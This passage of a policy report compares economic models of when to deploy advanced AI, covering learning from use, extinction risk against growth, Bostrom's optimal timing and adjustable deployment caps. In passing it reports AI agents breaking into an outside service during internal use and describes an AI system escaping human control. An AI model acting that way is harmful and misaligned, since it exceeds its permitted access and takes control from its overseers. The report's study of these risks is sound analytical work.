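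If people can stop using the AI, and both periods count equally, the regulator should allow full use whenever the chance of harm is below

2b / (d + b)

(The manuscript's general formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) With a *b* of 10 and a *d* of 90, the limit is 20 per cent. For a regulator who expected to learn nothing, it would be *b*/*d*, or 11 per cent. Between those limits, it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the AI is harmful.

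If people can't stop using a system, they learn more from wider use but also lock in more damage. When the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the best level of use in the first period is about 56 per cent. The table compares this with the other choices. In the last two rows, people learn nothing from use, and laboratory tests catch one harmful system in five, which usually lowers the danger from 10 to 8 per cent.

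| Where the information comes from | Can people stop? | Worth of waiting | Worth of 56% use | Worth of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | 1 | 6.1 | 10 |
| Use | No | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Laboratory tests | Yes | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Laboratory tests | No | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2 |

Waiting is best only in the bottom row, where testing reveals the danger and nobody can undo a launch. Acemoglu and Lensman assume something close to this, so the two models differ in their factual assumptions about learning but hardly at all in their economics.

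Gans is writing about lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he regards as similar to the potential harms of earlier information technology. People can notice and respond to such damage while it is still limited. But if the first clear sign of danger is that an AI system has already escaped human control, it is too late to act on that information.

### How much risk is growth worth?

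Neither model so far includes a value for human survival. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) adds one, using the same evidence that governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety. Americans behave as if avoiding a death were worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, this is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000 per person.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* for every year it runs, but each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction. Write *v* for the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, which is now 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

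δ × v ≤ g

As people get richer, *v* rises, because another car or holiday adds less to a life than the first did, while there is more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, *v* rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. When γ is 2, a doubling of consumption takes *v* from 6 to 13. The table gives the results from Jones's working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), for AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year.

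| γ | How long to run AI if the yearly risk is 1% | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | The same if the yearly risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | Don't run it |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | Don't run it |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | Don't run it |

Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 per cent risk figures. Experts disagree by much more than the difference between them, yet moving from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. The choice of γ matters almost as much. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today, so no amount of growth could justify an extinction risk above 14 per cent.

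People in poor countries may have reason to accept more risk. With γ at 2, *v* is 2.5 for someone on half the average American's consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. That person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth, while the average American should accept at most 1.7 per cent.

In the common case, suppose the catastrophe would be extinction and launching a year earlier would raise consumption by 10 per cent from then on. For the average American, that is $4,000 a year for 40 years, or $160,000. The extra two percentage points of risk from launching early cost $200,000 at $10 million per life, so waiting is slightly better.

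But this counts only consumption. Jones finds that AI which reduces mortality can justify far larger risks, because the lives it saves and the lives it endangers are measured in the same units, and lives don't lose value as people get richer. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. If launching earlier saved everyone who would have died during the year of waiting, the reduced risk of death would be worth a further $75,000 to the average person. Launching now would then be worth $235,000 against $200,000. That assumption is optimistic about how fast new medicine reaches patients, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

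### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also deliberately leaves out the unborn and asks what timing would be best for people now alive. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy, compared with never launching, if the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent.

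A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when it is safer. If *p(t)* is the chance of catastrophe at a launch *t* years from now, the expected years of life are

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The first part is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. The next table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

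| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now is 5% | Risk now is 20% | Risk now is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. The longest delays are recommended when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because very slow research gains too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, and very fast research needs only a short one.

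These results depend heavily on how people value the future. With a current risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, the best delay becomes 29 years, because distant centuries of life then count for little. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

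Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building and deploying it. He expects the pause to be much more useful, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause is about nine months. If the developer could also skip the five years, it would do best to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the developer builds the system quickly and then takes time before deploying it.

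Nobody has measured those rates of progress. The advice also assumes that a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal use, so holding a system back from deployment may not be very safe. If a developer can't contain its own systems, finishing one sooner brings forward the most dangerous period.

A fixed pause is also a crude way to use new information. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Testing is valuable in both scenarios, but it doesn't always lead to a longer wait.

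In the common case, Bostrom's formula gives an average of 1,260 years for launching now and 1,257 for waiting a year, and the best delay is only about five weeks. These results assume a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which fits an average remaining life of 40 years. But most people now alive are decades from death, and the actual death rate is about 0.75 per cent, so the assumption makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. With the actual rate, waiting a year gives 1,279 years, and the best delay is about five years.

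People's interests also conflict in ways the average doesn't show. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from deployment.

A bigger objection is that the formula treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 10 per cent of people die. Almost anyone who cares what happens after their own lifetime would think the chance of extinction much worse. Bostrom says in a footnote that the formula's chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worries that people will quote the calculation as support for speeding up, although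 it assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

If future people count as much as those alive today, a year's delay seems to do almost no harm. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of losing that future by two percentage points would be worth as much as 20 million of those years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from this perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk.

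Toby Ord and William MacAskill add an argument from option value. Both are philosophers associated with longtermism, the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures in which people survive but can never recover. He wants humanity to make itself safe first, then spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future it wants. MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could lock in the values of whoever controls it. If that happened today, society's moral mistakes might last indefinitely. A society that waits can still deploy advanced AI later, but it may never be able to undo a deployment.

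This argument holds only if waiting is fairly safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that superintelligence can also protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. In the common case, the 2.2 per cent improvement from waiting is worthwhile only if other dangers have less than a 2.2 per cent chance of ending civilisation during the year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also notes that selfish actors would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques doesn't always help. A government that would refuse to launch at a 20 per cent risk might go ahead once better techniques had reduced the risk to 5 per cent.

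Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can reduce the total risk. If each level of technology carries a given risk per year, moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time people are exposed to that risk. Bostrom, summarising Aschenbrenner's earlier work, adds that a richer society can afford to spend more on safety, so growth may shorten a period in which people can build terrible weapons but can't yet afford good protection. For example, a 50-year period with a risk of 1 per cent a year carries a total risk of 39 per cent. If faster growth cut the period to 30 years but raised the yearly risk to 1.2 per cent, the total would be 30 per cent.

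Whether waiting is safer depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for moving faster is strongest for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, because a delay in AI would leave them in place for longer. It is much weaker for dangers that a new AI system would create, because if the danger comes from taking each new step, going faster exposes people to the same steps with less time to prepare. Gan's model of the takeoff period includes both kinds of danger, and slowing down helps in its baseline.

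### Will later decision-makers be any better?

Waiting helps only if later decision-makers know more than today's and act on what they know. In the worked example at the start of this report, waiting was better than an irreversible launch only if the tests caught more than five in eight harmful models. Meeting that threshold also depends on whether leaders act on what they learn. If later leaders have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a harmful system but only a 60 per cent chance of acting on that knowledge, they will stop 54 per cent of such systems. That is less than five in eight, so an irreversible launch today would be better than waiting, however much society had learned in the meantime.

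Future leaders may also be worse than today's. A delay could outlast the leaders who agreed to it and leave the decision to a government that wants AI mainly as a way to stay in power. MacAskill's fear of locked-in values is a reason not to let today's leaders settle the future, but it also gives someone who trusts them more than their likely successors a reason to act while they are still in charge.

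Options to stop harmful systems tend to be least available where people need them most. Suppose the world has an even chance of becoming careful or careless. In the careful world, 10 per cent of systems are harmful and people stop 90 per cent of those. In the careless world, 30 per cent are harmful and people stop 20 per cent of those. An analyst who multiplied the averages, 20 per cent harmful and 55 per cent stopped, would expect the option to prevent harm in 11 per cent of cases. The true figure is 7.5 per cent, because the world with more harmful systems is also worse at stopping them.

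None of this makes delay useless. But if the weakness lies in motives, binding stopping rules help more than another year of laboratory research.

People could also make the opposite mistake of keeping the option to launch and never using it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps finding reasons not to get into cold water. Even without such weakness of will, launch may be put off indefinitely because the people deciding at any given time are neither old nor ill and can comfortably wait another decade. He also worries that a ban that begins as a brief pause could become permanent. For a longtermist who thinks a good future requires superintelligence, that would be an existential catastrophe too. In the common case, a year's delay does more harm than good by this standard if it adds more than a 2.2 per cent chance that nobody ever launches.

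### One delay, five answers

The table applies each way of thinking to the same case, in which the risk is 10 per cent today and 8 per cent in a year.

| Way of thinking | What it adds to the case | Answer | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time reveals the danger, and the developer may get stuck | Wait | Less than a one in four chance of getting stuck |
| Gans | Use reveals the danger, and people can stop | Launch fully | Learning from tests alone, with no way to stop |
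| Jones, counting consumption only | An earlier launch makes people 10% richer | Wait | Less than 1.6 points of extra risk, or enough lives saved by medicine |
| Bostrom | 2.5% of people die during the year | Launch within weeks | The actual death rate of about 0.75% |
| Longtermist | Nearly all value lies in the far future | Wait | More than a 2.2% chance that the delay itself loses that future |

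Some of these disagreements are about facts that people could investigate. A developer can find out which dangers show up in laboratory tests and how long it takes to withdraw a product. Researchers can estimate how many lives an earlier launch would save. New medicines need clinical trials and factories, so a system launched in January will not prevent many deaths by December. That weakens both Bostrom's case for hurrying and the medical exception in Jones, at least for a one-year delay.

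Whether future people count as much as existing ones is a moral question that testing AI systems can't answer, but the answer matters less for a one-year delay than for a long one. At the actual death rate, both Bostrom's formula and the longtermist argument favour waiting a year in the common case. After about five years, Bostrom's formula favours launching, while a longtermist might still prefer to wait.

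Nearly all of these analyses depend on how much waiting reduces the risk. If a year of work reduced it only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, Bostrom's formula would favour launching now even with the lower death rate, and so would Jones's comparison of consumption and risk.

### A speed limit that adjusts

A regulator rarely knows how a company will learn about a danger, or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works tolerably well without this knowledge. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns both from using the technology and from the passage of time, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. It wants to scale up more than society does, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

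The best rule in this setting is a cap on how far the technology can spread by each date. The regulator raises the cap as good news arrives and leaves it unchanged after bad news. The company pays no tax or penalty for scaling up to the cap, but it is forbidden to go further. To set the cap, the regulator asks how far it would scale the technology itself, based only on its own information.

In Gans's example with irreversible use, the regulator would let the technology reach 56 per cent of users in the first period. If nobody found any harm, it would then allow everyone to use it. Otherwise it would keep the cap at 56 per cent. A company with no private information will expand use to each limit, so society gets the outcome the regulator would have chosen. If the company holds back, society does at least as well. A company that is keener than the public to deploy but still holds back has probably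 learned something worrying.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, however the company learns and however much keener than society it is. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace with a clearly better one. A threat to ban a product forever after one minor incident might deter carelessness, but everyone can see that the regulator would be tempted to withdraw it. The result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe.

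An adjustable cap suits AI better than a pause of fixed length, because it slows deployment most when people know least and can still let a small number of users try the system. But the model behind the cap includes only one company and no foreign rivals, so it doesn't show what a country should do if its own cap would let another country take the lead. The regulator also has to decide how far it would scale the technology itself, so it must take a view on everything that Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, Jones and Bostrom disagree about. And because every step in the model is irreversible, the cap would be too strict for a system that a developer can withdraw. A regulator could reasonably set a higher cap for an AI system that the developer runs on its own servers than for one whose weights the developer plans to publish.
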